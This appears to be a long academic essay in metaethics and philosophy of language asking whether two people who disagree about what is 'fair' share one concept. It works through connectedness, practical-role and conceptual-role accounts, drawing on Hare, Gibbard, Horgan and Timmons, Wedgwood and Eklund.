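The Schroeters explain the impression by a mental filing system. The mind stores memories, beliefs and habits of response in files, and it treats everything in one file as being about the same thing. Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh (2020), in *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements*, describe a lawyer named Fred who keeps seeing a flamboyantly dressed woman on his tram and wonders whether she is an artist or a publicist. He doesn't know her name and has no settled opinion of what she does, but each new guess goes into the same file. Some direct link of this kind seems unavoidable, because if Fred needed a separate judgement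 that two of his thoughts were about the same woman, he would need a further judgement to connect that one to the two thoughts, and so on without end.

Files also connect across time and between people. Fred's file today contains memories he formed last week, when the file also held memories he has since lost. When someone says "Macron", a listener normally assigns the remark to their own Macron file without deliberating. Chains of such links make up what the Schroeters call a representational tradition.

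Joining a tradition takes very little knowledge. In one of Schroeter and colleagues' examples, one speaker calls Ruth Crawford Seeger the most important American composer of the twentieth century, another denies it, and a third asks who she is. The third speaker may know only that Crawford Seeger is the person the others are discussing, but is already asking about the same woman.

The three philosophers compare this with an approach to personal identity. A woman of eighty might be the same person as a girl of eight because both have the same soul or core memories, or because a continuous causal chain connects them, even if they have little in common. The connectedness account treats Ana's and Ben's uses of "fair" in the second way.

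### Interpreting a whole tradition

These links do not by themselves determine what a word refers to. On a matching account, we work out what Ana and Ben each refer to, and then compare. On the connectedness account, we start with the whole tradition, presume that its members have all been talking about one thing, and look for an interpretation that makes this true.

The interpreter first asks which interests have sustained and justified the practice of using the word. The Schroeters use "free will" as an example. People distinguish free actions from those done under duress, and they hold each other accountable for what they do freely. Some theorists think the distinction mainly serves to separate actions caused by the agent from those caused by outside forces. Others think it mainly serves to assign praise and blame. Choosing between these views requires history and observation, but also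 a judgement about which interests have done most to make the practice worthwhile.

The interpreter then looks for whatever best serves those interests, given the facts. If the point of calling actions free is to assign praise and blame, a free action may require some capacity for reflection and the absence of certain psychological pressures. A man who steals from a compulsion he cannot resist acts freely on a simple causal view, because the impulse comes from within him, but on the praise-and-blame view the theft is unfree if he isn't to blame for it. Two people who disagree about whether he acted freely can still share the concept of free will, because the best interpretation of the practice they both belong to determines which of them is right.

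Sometimes no single interpretation fits every use of a word. The British philosopher Gareth Evans discussed "Madagascar", which, as the story goes, named a region of the African mainland until Marco Polo mistook it for the name of the island. Speakers passed the word on without a break, each intending to talk about the same place as the last. But early users were collecting information about the mainland and later ones about the island, and no single place fits both sets of information. In such a case the interpreter divides the tradition, taking early uses to refer to the mainland and later uses to refer to the island. Each group then counts as having kept track of one place, as its members intended.

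By presuming that they share a topic, speakers help to make it true that they do. If they try to find an interpretation they can justify to each other, and correct their own use to match, they give interpreters good reason to assign their words the same reference. The Schroeters call this "bootstrapping".

They state three conditions for two uses of a word to express the same concept. The uses must belong to one continuous tradition (connectedness). The understanding and history behind them must not differ so radically that no single interpretation fits both (congruence). And the interests that the tradition serves must require a single reference for all its uses (univocal reference). For each condition, the table gives a case that fails it.

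| Two uses of a word | Connected? | Congruent? | Univocal reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" here, and on a distant planet that has H₂O but no contact with Earth | no | yes | yes |
| "Madagascar" before Marco Polo, and today | yes | no | only after a split |
| "Tall" of a child, and of a man | yes | yes | no, it varies with context |

Congruence is compatible with very large differences. Schroeter and colleagues think that a person could deny that it is right to save a drowning toddler, or that cruelty is wrong, and still have the ordinary concept of moral rightness, as long as enough of the rest of their moral thinking was familiar. But someone who thought that counting blades of grass was the only right action, and who could not be moved by any argument about human welfare, would probably not have the concept.

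### What the account implies about Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben learned "fair" from the same community and hear each other's use of it as their own, so they meet the first condition. They probably meet the second as well, because they agree about cases of equal work and both expect an unfair division to be put right.

It is less certain whether their tradition requires a single reference. Hart compared "just" with "tall", and if "fair" worked exactly like "tall", it would fail the third condition. Schroeter and Schroeter (2018), in *Keeping track of what's right*, argue against treating central normative words this way. They find that central normative concepts share three features that make concepts of objects and natural kinds aim at stable, objective things. This supports the view that people who call a division fair are *trying* to pick out one property, but they could still fail to do so.

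Ana and Ben may also disagree about the interests, which is a harder problem. Ana may think that people call divisions fair or unfair so that partners can deal with one another as equals, while Ben may think they do so to make effort worthwhile. Each view of the practice supports its holder's criterion. If the history of the practice and good reasoning favour Ana's view, Ben has been misapplying a concept they share. If the two views are equally good, interpretation splits the tradition in two, and their quarrel is verbal.

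The Schroeters do not claim to have an algorithm for such cases. They say that the participants should be able to justify an interpretation to each other, which is difficult for Ana and Ben because, by stipulation, no amount of reflection would bring them to agree. Jackson's account also had trouble here, but the Schroeters can respond better because they interpret a whole community's use over many generations. Two people who would never agree are not enough to split a tradition, although two large and lasting schools of opinion might be.

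### Dworkin's lawyers

Lawyers often disagree in this way, and the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin built a theory of law around such disagreements. In an example from Schroeter and colleagues, Fred, the lawyer on the tram, is defending a newspaper that a businessman has sued for defamation. The newspaper reported that the businessman was helping the police investigate a suspected mafia boss. Fred argues that a report is defamatory only if it lowers someone's reputation among right-thinking people, who approve of helping the police. Brooke, the businessman's lawyer, replies that the law is concerned with harm to reputation, and that among her client's associates no reputation is more dangerous than that of an informer. They apply different tests for defamation, but they are clearly arguing about the same branch of law.

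Dworkin was arguing against Hart, who held that the officials of a working legal system share a "rule of recognition", which sets out the basic tests for what counts as law there. On Dworkin's reading, this shared rule allows lawyers to discuss the same law, and two judges who accepted different rules would in effect be discussing the laws of different countries. Dworkin replied that judges do disagree about the basic tests, and that when they do, they are disagreeing about the same thing.

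In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of concept. People share a *criterial* concept because they agree, except in borderline cases, about how to identify examples of it. They share an *interpretive* concept because they take part in the same practices that use the concept. They take it to stand for a value, but disagree about which values best justify those practices. He thought that law, liberty and equality were interpretive. Fairness would fit the description well, since Ana and Ben share a practice of dividing coins and complaining about the division, but disagree about what justifies it.

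Schroeter and colleagues accept most of this but object that Dworkin never explained what people must share, how sharing it settles what they are talking about, or how the two kinds of concept fit together in one thought. Someone who thinks that it is unfair to pay bachelors less, for instance, seems to use both an interpretive concept (unfairness) and a criterial one (bachelor). Their own account is meant to cover both kinds. Dworkin also hoped that a theory of concepts would support natural law over its rivals and free people from taking a position in metaethics, but Schroeter and colleagues doubt that it can do either.

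### Sharing an origin

R. M. Sainsbury and Michael Tye offer a simpler historical account in *Seven Puzzles of Thought and How to Solve Them* (2012). They hold that a concept's origin makes it the concept it is, regardless of what its users believe or what evidence they would accept. The concepts of the morning star and the evening star differ because people introduced them separately.

On this view, Ana and Ben share the concept of fairness if their uses of the word go back to one source, and we can find out whether they do without interpreting the practice. The child who calls any division into neat piles "fair" shares the concept too, as long as she is using the word she heard from adults. Defenders of matching had to say that she has a different concept, and on the connectedness account she might or might not meet the congruence condition.

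A common origin makes concepts easy to share, but it does not obviously ensure a common subject matter, as "Madagascar" shows. One could hold that Marco Polo's mistake was a new origin, although he did not intend to introduce anything, or that a single concept survived and changed its reference. But if the concept survived, a medieval sailor who said that Madagascar was on the mainland and a modern one who denies it would share the concept and both be right. The Schroeters added congruence and univocal reference to rule out this result.

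### Changes that nobody notices

If history helps to determine which concept a person is using, the person may be unable to tell whether the concept has changed. The Schroeters adapt a case from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. A man once saw the tenor Luciano Pavarotti floating in Lake Taupo in New Zealand. Somebody later moved the man to Twin Earth without his knowledge, and he has lived there for many years. One day he sees Twin Pavarotti floating in a hotel pool, remembers the lake, and concludes that Pavarotti is floating again.

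On the connectedness account, his memory is about one man and his perception is about another, so he is using two concepts although he seems to be using one. His inference is invalid, and he could not discover this by thinking harder. Many philosophers find that unacceptable. Michael Dummett held that anyone who attaches a meaning to each of two words must know whether those meanings are the same.

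Rival accounts make the man's inference valid by allowing the reference of his "Pavarotti" file to change over time. On François Recanati's version, the whole file comes to refer to neither man determinately. On Simon Prosser's, it eventually refers to Twin Pavarotti. The man's memory of the lake then becomes false, although it was true when he formed it and he has done nothing wrong since. The Schroeters think that making the inference valid does not justify this result. They would let him keep the memory and, if he ever learned of the move, advise him to sort his beliefs into two files. They agree that he is blameless. On their account, concepts set a standard for a thinker's beliefs over a lifetime, and he can fall short of it without being irrational.

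They concede that the rival accounts may better explain how someone reasons at a given moment. But accounts that tie concepts to the present state of one person's file do not preserve the logical relations between different people's thoughts. An account on which Ana can contradict Ben has to allow that people can sometimes be mistaken about whether they are using the same concept. This limits what Ana and Ben can infer from their strong impression that they are talking about the same thing, because they would have had that impression even if the correct interpretation had split their tradition in two.

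### Vague boundaries and transitivity

On his first day on Twin Earth, the man's word "Pavarotti" still refers to the singer he knew on Earth. Ten years later, at least some of his new thoughts are about Twin Pavarotti. No single day seems enough to change the reference, but if no day changes it, it can't have changed after ten years. The Schroeters accept that for a while there is no fact about which man his new thoughts concern. Sameness of concept therefore has vague boundaries, and one can't safely infer from each day to the next that the concept stays the same across the whole period.

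They respond by treating precise concepts as a useful idealisation. The ideal gas law falsely describes molecules as points that do not interact, but it shows a real pattern and works well under ordinary conditions. They suggest that we can likewise treat "is the same concept as" as exact and transitive, as long as we avoid periods of transition.

This defence is reasonable if such periods are rare. The Schroeters say that drift is the exception, but in the same paper they call drift of the "Madagascar" kind ubiquitous in natural language. These claims could both be true if most words drift at some time but most uses fall in stable periods. Showing that "fair" is now in a stable period would take a historian of the word.

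The defence gives the connectedness account an advantage over the view that concepts only need to be similar. On this account, all eleven people in the line from Ana to Ben can belong to one tradition with one reference, and small differences in their criteria need not add up to a difference in concept.

Another threat to transitivity does not depend on vagueness. In an example from Saul Kripke, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and, separately, of a politician called Paderewski. He does not realize that they are the same man. Peter has two files, and each belongs to the public tradition of talking about Paderewski. By the three conditions, each file expresses the same concept as the public name, so the two files should express the same concept as each other. Yet Peter can rationally believe that one Paderewski is musical and the other is not, and the Schroeters take this to mean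 that he has two concepts. They agree that the case shows that their conditions are not sufficient. They suggest that Peter is not fully competent with the public concept, but they do not say what the missing condition is.

### Communities with no common history

The connectedness account also implies that people with no causal connection cannot share a concept, however alike they are. On this account, nobody on Earth shares the concept of water with anybody on Twin Earth, and they still wouldn't if both planets had H₂O. The Schroeters say their account covers the concept of the number three, so two peoples who learned to count independently would not share that concept either.

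The Schroeters accept this consequence. They argue that what people ordinarily say about "the same concept" varies with their purposes, so every systematic theory will contradict some of it. A matching account does too, because it implies that Putnam and the botanists don't share the concept of an elm. Schroeter and colleagues think their own account lets people share concepts despite deep disagreement, and that this more than makes up for the conflict with ordinary talk.

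The loss is easier to accept for "elm" than for "fair". Suppose some islanders who have never had contact with the rest of the world divide their catch of fish into equal shares and call such a division "tavo". When a division is not tavo, they object, expect an answer and ask to divide the fish again. An islander would agree with Ana about all four divisions of the coins, whereas Ben disagrees with her about three. On the connectedness account, Ana may share the concept of fairness with Ben, but she cannot share it with the islander until the islanders have contact with the outside world.

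## The view that a common practical role makes the concept the same

A linguist who lived among the islanders would probably translate "tavo" as "fair". Suppose people on a neighbouring island used "tavo" for shares in proportion to each person's work, and complained in the same way when a division was not tavo. She would probably translate their word as "fair" too, even if she knew nothing about the history of either word. The English philosopher R. M. Hare built a theory of evaluative words on translations like these, which depend more on what people do when they apply a word than on what they apply it to.

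### Hare's missionary

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare imagined a missionary who arrives on an island of cannibals with a grammar book. According to the book, the cannibals' most general word of commendation happens to be "good". The missionary uses the word for people who are meek and gentle, whereas the cannibals use it for people who are bold and collect many scalps. His choices surprise them, but they understand that he is commending the people he calls good.

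Hare thought that the missionary and a cannibal would plainly disagree if the missionary called a gentle man with no scalps good and the cannibal denied it. But if the meaning of "good" consisted only in each side's standards for applying it, both would be right and they would have nothing to argue about. As Merli (2002) reconstructs the argument in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, people can really disagree only if they are talking about the same thing. Groups with very different standards for "good" can really disagree, so they must share some part of its meaning other than the standards. Hare took that part to be commendation. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, report that many philosophers have agreed with him that the missionary and the cannibals mean the same thing by "good".

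The argument works by elimination. It rules out some rivals, because the missionary and the cannibals have no common history or experts to secure a shared concept. But their uses of "good" have more in common than commending, since both sides apply the word to people because of their character. Hare also stipulates that the grammar book translates the word correctly, which a defender of matching accounts would deny. Some philosophers, including Elliott and Isserow in *Moral Kombat* (2024), deny that real disagreement requires shared meaning.

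### Commending and describing

Hare distinguished descriptive meaning from prescriptive, or evaluative, meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, a statement has descriptive meaning to the extent that factual conditions for applying it correctly define what it means, and prescriptive meaning if it entails at least one imperative, with the help of factual statements where necessary. "You ought to return the coins" entails "Return the coins", and anyone who sincerely accepts it has an overriding desire that you return them.

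A word can have both evaluative and descriptive meaning. Where everyone judges apples by their sweetness, a grocer who calls an apple good recommends it and also tells the customer that it is sweet. If people came to prefer sour apples, they would still use "good" to recommend apples, but the grocer would now be telling the customer that the apple was sour. The evaluative meaning would have stayed the same while the descriptive meaning changed.

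Hare thought the meaning of moral words lay in what a speaker does *in* using them. He criticized emotivism, the theory that moral words serve to express and arouse feelings, for looking instead at the effects a speaker achieves *by* using them. The missionary commends a gentle man in calling him good, even if the cannibals remain unimpressed. Two people's words can therefore have the same practical role even if they affect listeners differently.

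If "fair" works like this, Ana and Ben give the word the same evaluative meaning but different descriptive meanings. Ana prescribes accepting the 50–50 split when she calls it fair, and Ben prescribes refusing it when he calls it unfair, so nobody can follow both prescriptions.

### Gibbard's plans

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard replaced Hare's imperatives with plans. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he proposed that judging that one ought to do something, in the sense of "ought" that settles what to do, is planning to do it.

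Two people's plans do not usually conflict. Ana may plan to go home early while Ben plans to stay late. Gibbard therefore included plans for situations the planner will never face, such as what to do if one were Caesar at the Rubicon. If Ben thinks he ought to refuse the 50–50 split, and Ana thinks he ought to accept it, then Ana has a plan for Ben's position that conflicts with his own.

Gibbard represented the content of such a judgement as the set of pairs of a possible world and a "hyperplan" that are compatible with it. A hyperplan is a complete plan that either permits or rules out each option in every possible situation. The table shows this for the judgement that Ben ought to accept the 50–50 split. For simplicity, it includes only two ways the work might have been divided and two plans.

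| Contributions | Plan to accept equal splits and refuse all others | Plan to accept proportional splits and refuse all others |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | compatible | compatible |
| 60/40 | compatible | ruled out |

Ana and Ben both know that the contributions were 60/40, so they disagree only about the plan. The judgement that Ben ought to accept the split has the same content for both of them, which is the three compatible pairs. Ana accepts this judgement and Ben rejects it, so they contradict each other about a single thought. We can say this without first finding a property that "ought" refers to for both. The shared content also allows for testimony. If someone who doesn't know the contributions hears from a friend she trusts that Ben ought to accept the split, she can rule out the fourth pair, although she can't tell which of the other three is correct.

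### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons combined Hare's idea with Putnam's thought experiment. They were arguing against Boyd's theory that a moral word refers to the natural property that causally regulates its use, and against David Brink's related view that the best moral theory describes that property. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), they describe their work as reinforcing Hare's.

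They imagined a planet, Moral Twin Earth, that is much like Earth except that different properties regulate how people use moral words. Let us suppose that consequentialist properties, such as producing the most happiness, regulate the use of "right" on Earth, while deontological ones, such as conforming to a principle that everyone could will as a universal law, regulate it on Moral Twin Earth. People there disregard options that they could not will as a universal law. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* adds that they resent others who take such options.

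The words "good" and "right" guide deliberation in the same way on Earth and Moral Twin Earth. Elliott and Isserow quote a later statement of the case, in which people on Moral Twin Earth use these words to reason about well-being. They are normally disposed to act on their moral judgements and usually treat them as overriding other considerations.

Suppose a visitor from Earth says it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and her host says it is not. On Boyd's theory, they are talking about different properties, so they may both be correct. Horgan and Timmons think that competent speakers would instead take the two to disagree about what is right, and would translate the host's word as "right".

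The verdict is different for Putnam's "water." A visitor to his Twin Earth might at first argue with her hosts about whether the liquid in the lakes is water. Once a chemist explained that it was XYZ, they could agree to use two words and would have nothing left to argue about. The visitor to Moral Twin Earth and her host could also introduce two words, one for each planet's property, but they would still have to decide whether to kill the innocent person.

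Horgan and Timmons also put the contrast in terms of questions. Competent speakers who know that H₂O regulates their use of "water" regard it as settled that H₂O is water, but those who know that pleasure regulates their use of "good" can still ask whether pleasure is good. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord objects in *Good on Twin Earth* that knowing the word "water" does not settle whether H₂O is water either, because the causal theory of reference is a hypothesis that a competent speaker could doubt. This is a fair objection to the argument about questions, but it does not affect the comparison of the two visits.

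In the 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons replace the twin planet with Martians, who would converge on a deontological theory after ideal reflection, while humans would converge on a consequentialist one. Horgan and Timmons call it chauvinistic to build one group's standards into the meaning of moral words. They also doubt that humans really would converge. Putnam once described a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thought it morally wrong for governments to fund schools, even if poor children would then grow up illiterate. Putnam thought this view gave too much weight to property rights, and both men had thought about the question for years. If different properties regulated their moral words, Boyd's theory would imply that they were not really disagreeing.

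The thought experiment counts against Boyd if the intuition is reliable, but it does not by itself show that practical role explains the intuition. Elliott and Isserow describe a contrasting case in which people call an action "right" only if it involves significant cardiovascular activity, and say that "obligatory" actions promote fat loss. We would take these people to be talking about exercise. But the case changes the subject matter of the words as well as their role.

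To test whether a common practical role is enough by itself, we would have to imagine people who felt guilty when they missed a run, resented neighbours who sat down, and gave up everything else for the sake of their pulse. Hare would translate their word as "right". Many people would hesitate, as the Schroeters do about someone who thinks that counting blades of grass is the only right action. Both communities in Horgan and Timmons's example care about well-being, so the intuition that they share a concept may depend on some common subject matter as well as the common role.

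Some philosophers reject the intuition that people on the two planets would really disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses these critics. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuition against Jorn Sonderholm's argument that it is unreliable.

### Moral kinds and missing details

Sayre-McCord agrees that people who respond to different natural properties can mean the same thing by "good", but he explains this by what the word refers to, since a single normatively significant kind can include very different natural properties. If pleasure and the satisfaction of preferences are both good, then a community that uses "good" in response to pleasure and another that uses it in response to satisfied preferences may both be talking about goodness.

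Sayre-McCord thinks people's intuitions fit this explanation. Someone convinced that pleasure is the real nature of goodness, as H₂O is of water, should deny that a community responding to something else is talking about goodness. He observes that people who find this denial implausible tend to reject hedonism too. But hedonists have argued for centuries with people who put virtue above pleasure, and have seldom accused these opponents of changing the subject. He could answer that the same good things influenced how both sides used the word, but that would not apply to a hedonist's argument with strangers.

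*Good on Twin Earth* also directly challenges the practical-role view. Sayre-McCord imagines a community in which the word "justice" guides action as it does for us. But people there apply it only to whatever conforms to their existing social rules, and neither the rules nor what conforms to them is even roughly just. He thinks these people are talking about social approval and that we should not translate their word as "justice", even though we would disagree with them about what should guide action.

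Hare would say that they have the concept of justice and terrible standards for applying it. One test is how they would respond to a dissenter who called one of the rules unjust. "Justice" would seem a good translation if her neighbours understood her and defended the rule, but a poor one if they heard only a contradiction, as if she had said that an approved rule was not approved. A defender of the practical-role view can agree, because a word that people can't use to criticise existing rules has a different role in deliberation from one they can.

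Merli objects that Horgan and Timmons have not described Moral Twin Earth in enough detail. On Boyd's theory, what a moral word refers to depends on how people investigate moral questions, handle disputes and judge particular cases. If the two planets were alike in all of this, their inhabitants would eventually reach the same moral theory, so their practices must differ somewhere. Horgan and Timmons grant, for the sake of argument, that a single family of properties regulates all humans' use of moral words, however much humans disagree. Merli infers that a small departure from our practice would not change what "right" refers to. He thinks a larger departure would weaken our intuitions about shared meaning.

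Merli recognises that two communities might start out almost alike and still end with different theories. In that case, he would trust the judgement of people at the end of inquiry over our own. By then, the consequentialists on Earth would have considered the deontological theory and rejected it, and he thinks they would deny that the people on Moral Twin Earth meant the same by "right". This is less convincing, because to reject the theory as a mistaken account of what is right, they must have understood it as an account of what is right. It is unclear why meeting people who believed it should change that.

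Merli's argument about small departures also relies on what Horgan and Timmons grant about humans. If they are right about Putnam and Nozick, different properties may already regulate people's words on Earth, and the objection to Boyd does not need the example of a remote planet.

Merli also suggests a compromise. "Right" could refer to different natural properties on the two planets, while a further judgement about what to do, which he calls "the last ought before action", would express an attitude of the kind Gibbard describes. The visitor and her host would then mean different things by "right" and still be in conflict over whether to kill one person to save five. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a related problem: a visitor who knew everything that is right in Earth's sense and in Moral Twin Earth's sense would still have to decide which sense to consult. On Merli's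 proposal, the two communities share the concept she needs to ask that question because they share a practical role for it, but this does not give them a common concept of rightness.

### Thin and thick words

Philosophers call "good", "right" and "ought" thin because they evaluate things but barely describe them. "Cruel", "courageous" and "rude" are thick because they seem to describe as well as evaluate. Tiefensee (2023), in *Through thick and thin*, compares how far people can differ in applying each kind of word before they mean different things by it.

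Suppose one community calls actions "morally right" only if they rest on principles everyone could adopt, and another only if they have the best consequences. The two communities seem to disagree about morality. Now suppose one community calls people "courageous" for opposing moral wrongs at a risk to themselves, and another for making sacrifices to stand by friends and family. If they argue about someone who defended a stranger against bullies, they seem to be talking past each other, since the second community means something like "loyal". Tiefensee thinks descriptive words are even less stable. If one community applies "fish" to whales and another doesn't, she thinks their dispute about whales is verbal.

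The "fish" example depends on how people use the word. If both communities defer to biologists, on Putnam's account one of them is wrong about whales. The comparison between "right" and "courageous" also needs care, because the two communities' standards may differ more in one example than in the other.

Suppose a people use a word to condemn every broken promise and nothing else, and a dictionary translates it as "wrong". They would seem to have a very narrow morality. If the dictionary instead translated the word as "cruel", we would conclude that the dictionary was mistaken and that the word meant something like "faithless". The people condemn the same acts in both cases, but only "cruel" requires some connection with suffering.

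The standard explanation, which Hare could accept, is that a thick word combines evaluative and descriptive meaning. To share the concept, two people would then have to agree at least roughly in what they use the word to describe and in the practical role they give it. Tiefensee rejects this explanation. She holds that thin and thick words both make explicit what people commit themselves to doing when they accept certain statements, and that they differ only in scope.

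Tiefensee notes that some philosophers think thin and thick words differ only in degree and place "just" somewhere in between. If they are right, "fair" seems to belong there too. Practical role alone doesn't distinguish a complaint about unfairness from other complaints. Suppose Ben's coins are covered in mud. He may object, expect Ana to answer, and ask to divide the coins again using clean ones, without thinking the division unfair. A complaint about fairness has to concern how much each person gets and what entitles them to it.

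Ana and Ben do share that much of a description. Brun worried that a description this general may cover more than one concept. A defender of the practical-role view can reply that the description and the role together are more specific than either alone, since someone can classify divisions by what entitles people to a share without objecting to any of the divisions. A defender of matching will answer that Ana and Ben still differ about what the entitlement is.

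### People who are not moved

Some people seem to make moral judgements without being moved by them. Suppose Dora agrees with Ana about which divisions are fair. When someone offers her 60 coins for half the work, she says the division is unfair and takes the coins. She doesn't object, feels no guilt, and wouldn't mind if others did the same. Philosophers call someone like this an amoralist. She differs from a weak-willed person, who wants to do what she ought to but fails.

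If sharing a concept requires having the same practical response, Dora doesn't share Ana's concept of fairness. Yet if Ana was away when two other people divided some coins, and Dora tells her that the division was unfair, Ana learns just what she would have learned from a friend who cared about fairness.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare initially replied that people who don't try to do what they say they ought to may be psychologically incapable of it, or may be using "ought" in an off-colour way that lacks its full prescriptive meaning. Dora is capable of refusing the coins, so Hare would have to say that she uses "unfair" in the second way, perhaps to mean "what people round here call unfair".

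That reading fits someone who merely repeats other people's verdicts, but Dora may have opinions of her own. She might say that everyone in town, including Ana, is wrong to call a certain division fair, and give reasons that persuade Ana. If Dora used "unfair" to mean "what people round here call unfair", her claim would be plainly false, and Ana would have no reason to take it seriously.

A defender of the practical-role view can reply that the role belongs to the community's use of the word rather than to each speaker. Horgan and Timmons require only that people on the two planets are *normally* disposed to act on their moral judgements, which allows exceptions. Dora would share Ana's concept because she uses a word that has this role among the people she learned it from, and the islanders would share it because "tavo" has the same role among them. But then Dora's membership of a community,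 rather than a shared response, would explain why she and Ana share a concept, much as it explains why Burge's patient shares the concept of arthritis with his doctor.

Merli's compromise suggests another answer. Dora can think taking the coins is unfair without thinking that she ought, all things considered, to refuse them. Merli says people who decide what to do by considering only beauty or their own interest may have moral failings, but are not clearly incoherent. It is harder to imagine an amoralist about the last ought before action. If Dora concluded that refusing the coins was the thing to do, and then took them without reluctance or a change of mind, we would doubt that she had reached that conclusion.

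Weak-willed people do seem to reach such conclusions and act against them. Someone may place another bet while sincerely saying that she ought, all things considered, to stop gambling. Hare discussed such cases several times, and in a late article on weakness of will he acknowledged that different things go wrong in different cases. He thought something like Plato's division of the soul into parts may help explain some of them.

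## Whether a practical role can fix what a word refers to

Suppose Ana and Ben share the concept of fairness because "fair" has the same practical role for both of them. After 60/40 contributions, Ana calls the 50–50 split fair and Ben calls it unfair, so at most one of them is right. Something must determine which. Their criteria can't, since each of them applies their own criterion correctly. It seems the role can't either, since they have it in common.

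Expressivists, who hold as Gibbard does that such judgements express plans or attitudes, need not find anything in the word's meaning that settles which of the two is right. They can say that asking who is right is just asking whether the split is fair, which Ana and Ben have to answer by arguing about coins and work. Critics object that an expressivist must then count a split as fair whenever the speaker approves of it. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, accepts Simon Blackburn and Mark Schroeder's reply that "a split is fair if and only if I approve of it" is itself a claim about fairness, which an expressivist can reject like any other.

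Hare tried to derive a form of consequentialism from the practical role of moral judgements. He held that these judgements are prescriptive, that they override other considerations, and that whoever makes one must judge all relevantly similar cases alike. If he had succeeded, Eklund suggests, consequentialism would have a kind of objective backing without any independent moral facts, and both Ana and Ben might have to give up their rules and consider the effects of each split. But a people whose practical judgements lacked one of these features could ignore the derivation, since it would give them no reason to replace those judgements with moral ones.

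Realists believe that "fair" refers to a property that some splits have and others lack. A realist who also thinks that Ana and Ben share a concept because the word plays the same practical role for both of them has to explain how that role could determine which property the word refers to.

### Wedgwood's rule

Wedgwood (2001), in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms*, proposes that a moral term gets its meaning from its role in practical reasoning, and that this role also determines which property or relation, if any, the term stands for. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, compares theories of this kind with the view that "and" gets its meaning from the inferences people draw with it, which Peacocke listed. These inferences all preserve truth only if "A and B" is true when both parts are true and false otherwise. Anyone who draws these inferences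 with a word therefore means the same by it, whatever else they believe.

Wedgwood's rule leads from a judgement to a preference instead of to another judgement. Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, sets it out for a predicate B, which means roughly that a person ought, all things considered, to prefer one act to another:

Accepting "B(*x*, *y*, me, *t*)" commits a person to preferring *x* to *y* at time *t*.

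The rule alone does not specify which relation B stands for. Wedgwood supplies one by adding that a preference can be correct or mistaken, depending on whether it accords with the goal of practical reasoning. B then stands for the relation that holds among two acts *x* and *y*, a person *z* and a time *t* if and only if it is correct for *z* to prefer *x* to *y* at *t* and a mistake for *z* to prefer *y* to *x* at *t*. If someone accepts only true sentences of this form and has the preferences they commit her to, those preferences will all be correct, much as someone who reasons with "and" from true premises reaches only true conclusions.

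Suppose Ben has until noon to accept or refuse the 50–50 split. He judges that B(refuse, accept, me, noon), which commits him to preferring refusal. Ana judges that B(accept, refuse, Ben, noon). His judgement is true only if it would be a mistake for him to prefer accepting, and hers is true only if it would be correct for him to prefer accepting, so they can't both be right. They could both be wrong, for example if it would be correct for him to prefer either option. And if practical reasoning has no goal, B may not refer to anything. Eklund treats whether there is such a goal as a substantive question.

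The problem for Peacocke's approach was that it had to explain fairness by what *really* entitles people to a share, and Ana and Ben apply that idea by different criteria too. Wedgwood avoids this problem because only the theorist uses the notion of a correct preference, and Ana and Ben need not have it. But the role then fixes the reference only with the help of facts about which preferences are correct, and those are close to the facts that Ana and Ben are arguing about. If practical reasoning has a suitable goal, the theory implies that there is a single answer, but it doesn't help anyone find it. In this respect it is no worse than a theory of what "water" refers to, which leaves chemists to find out what water is made of.

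B is also a much thinner concept than fairness. Dora can think a division unfair without thinking that she ought to refuse it. One could extend the account to "unfair" by saying that the word refers to the property that makes it correct to object, expect an answer and ask for a new division. Since it may also be correct to object to muddy coins, the objection would have to concern what entitles people to their shares. Eklund reports a worry that none of our actual concepts may be as thin as B. He replies that, for his purposes, it would be enough if people *could* introduce such a concept. That would not be enough for Ana and Ben, because they are already using the word "fair" in their argument.

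### The same roles with different extensions

Eklund imagines a community whose words "good", "right" and "ought" have the same practical roles as ours but apply to different things. He marks their words with a star. If members of this community do what they know they ought\* to do, they do not do what they ought to do, even though they use "ought\*" to guide their actions exactly as we use "ought". To keep the case simple, he considers only the thinnest, all-things-considered uses of these words.

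The scenario resembles Moral Twin Earth, but Eklund asks what follows if such a community is possible, as several theories of reference, including Boyd's and Jackson's, imply. He doesn't rely on the intuition that the two communities mean the same by their words. Boyd considered the objection that the well-being of kings and aristocrats regulated talk of rights in the sixteenth century, when people spoke of the divine right of kings. He answered that human well-being in general had regulated moral words all along. Eklund points out that even if this is true, it could have been otherwise.

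Suppose these people are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good, and we tell them that they ought not to. They agree, but add that they ought\* to. We reply that what they ought\* to do is not what they really ought to do. They accept this too, but point out that sparing the child, which they ought to do, is not what they really ought\* to do. If they then kill the child, we may feel that they have missed something, even though each of their replies is true.

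It is hard to say what they have missed. If we ask which actions are *really* right, we use our own word, and the answer is trivially the actions that we correctly call "right". If they ask using their word, the answer favours them just as trivially. Eklund concludes that anyone who allows that such a community is possible has two unattractive options. One is to hold that there is a further question about whose words get things right, although nobody can state it. The other is to deny that there is a further question, which makes it difficult to see why what we ought to do should matter more than what we ought\* to do.

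Eklund objects to one attempt to state the question in neutral terms, which asks whose words pick out the more natural properties, those that mark real divisions in the world. In Eklund's example, two communities use "tasty" for different things, and one community's word happens to track a single chemical that its members enjoy. Their word picks out a more natural property, but that doesn't show that they have better taste.

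In his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, Eklund applies this problem to the "ardent realist", who holds that "reality itself favors certain ways of valuing and acting". A more modest realist can accept that facts about what people ought to do and facts about what they ought\* to do are equally objective. The ardent realist wants one set to be privileged. But if "privileged" is an evaluative word, the other community can have a starred version of it, and if it is purely descriptive, it seems not to capture what the ardent realist wants.

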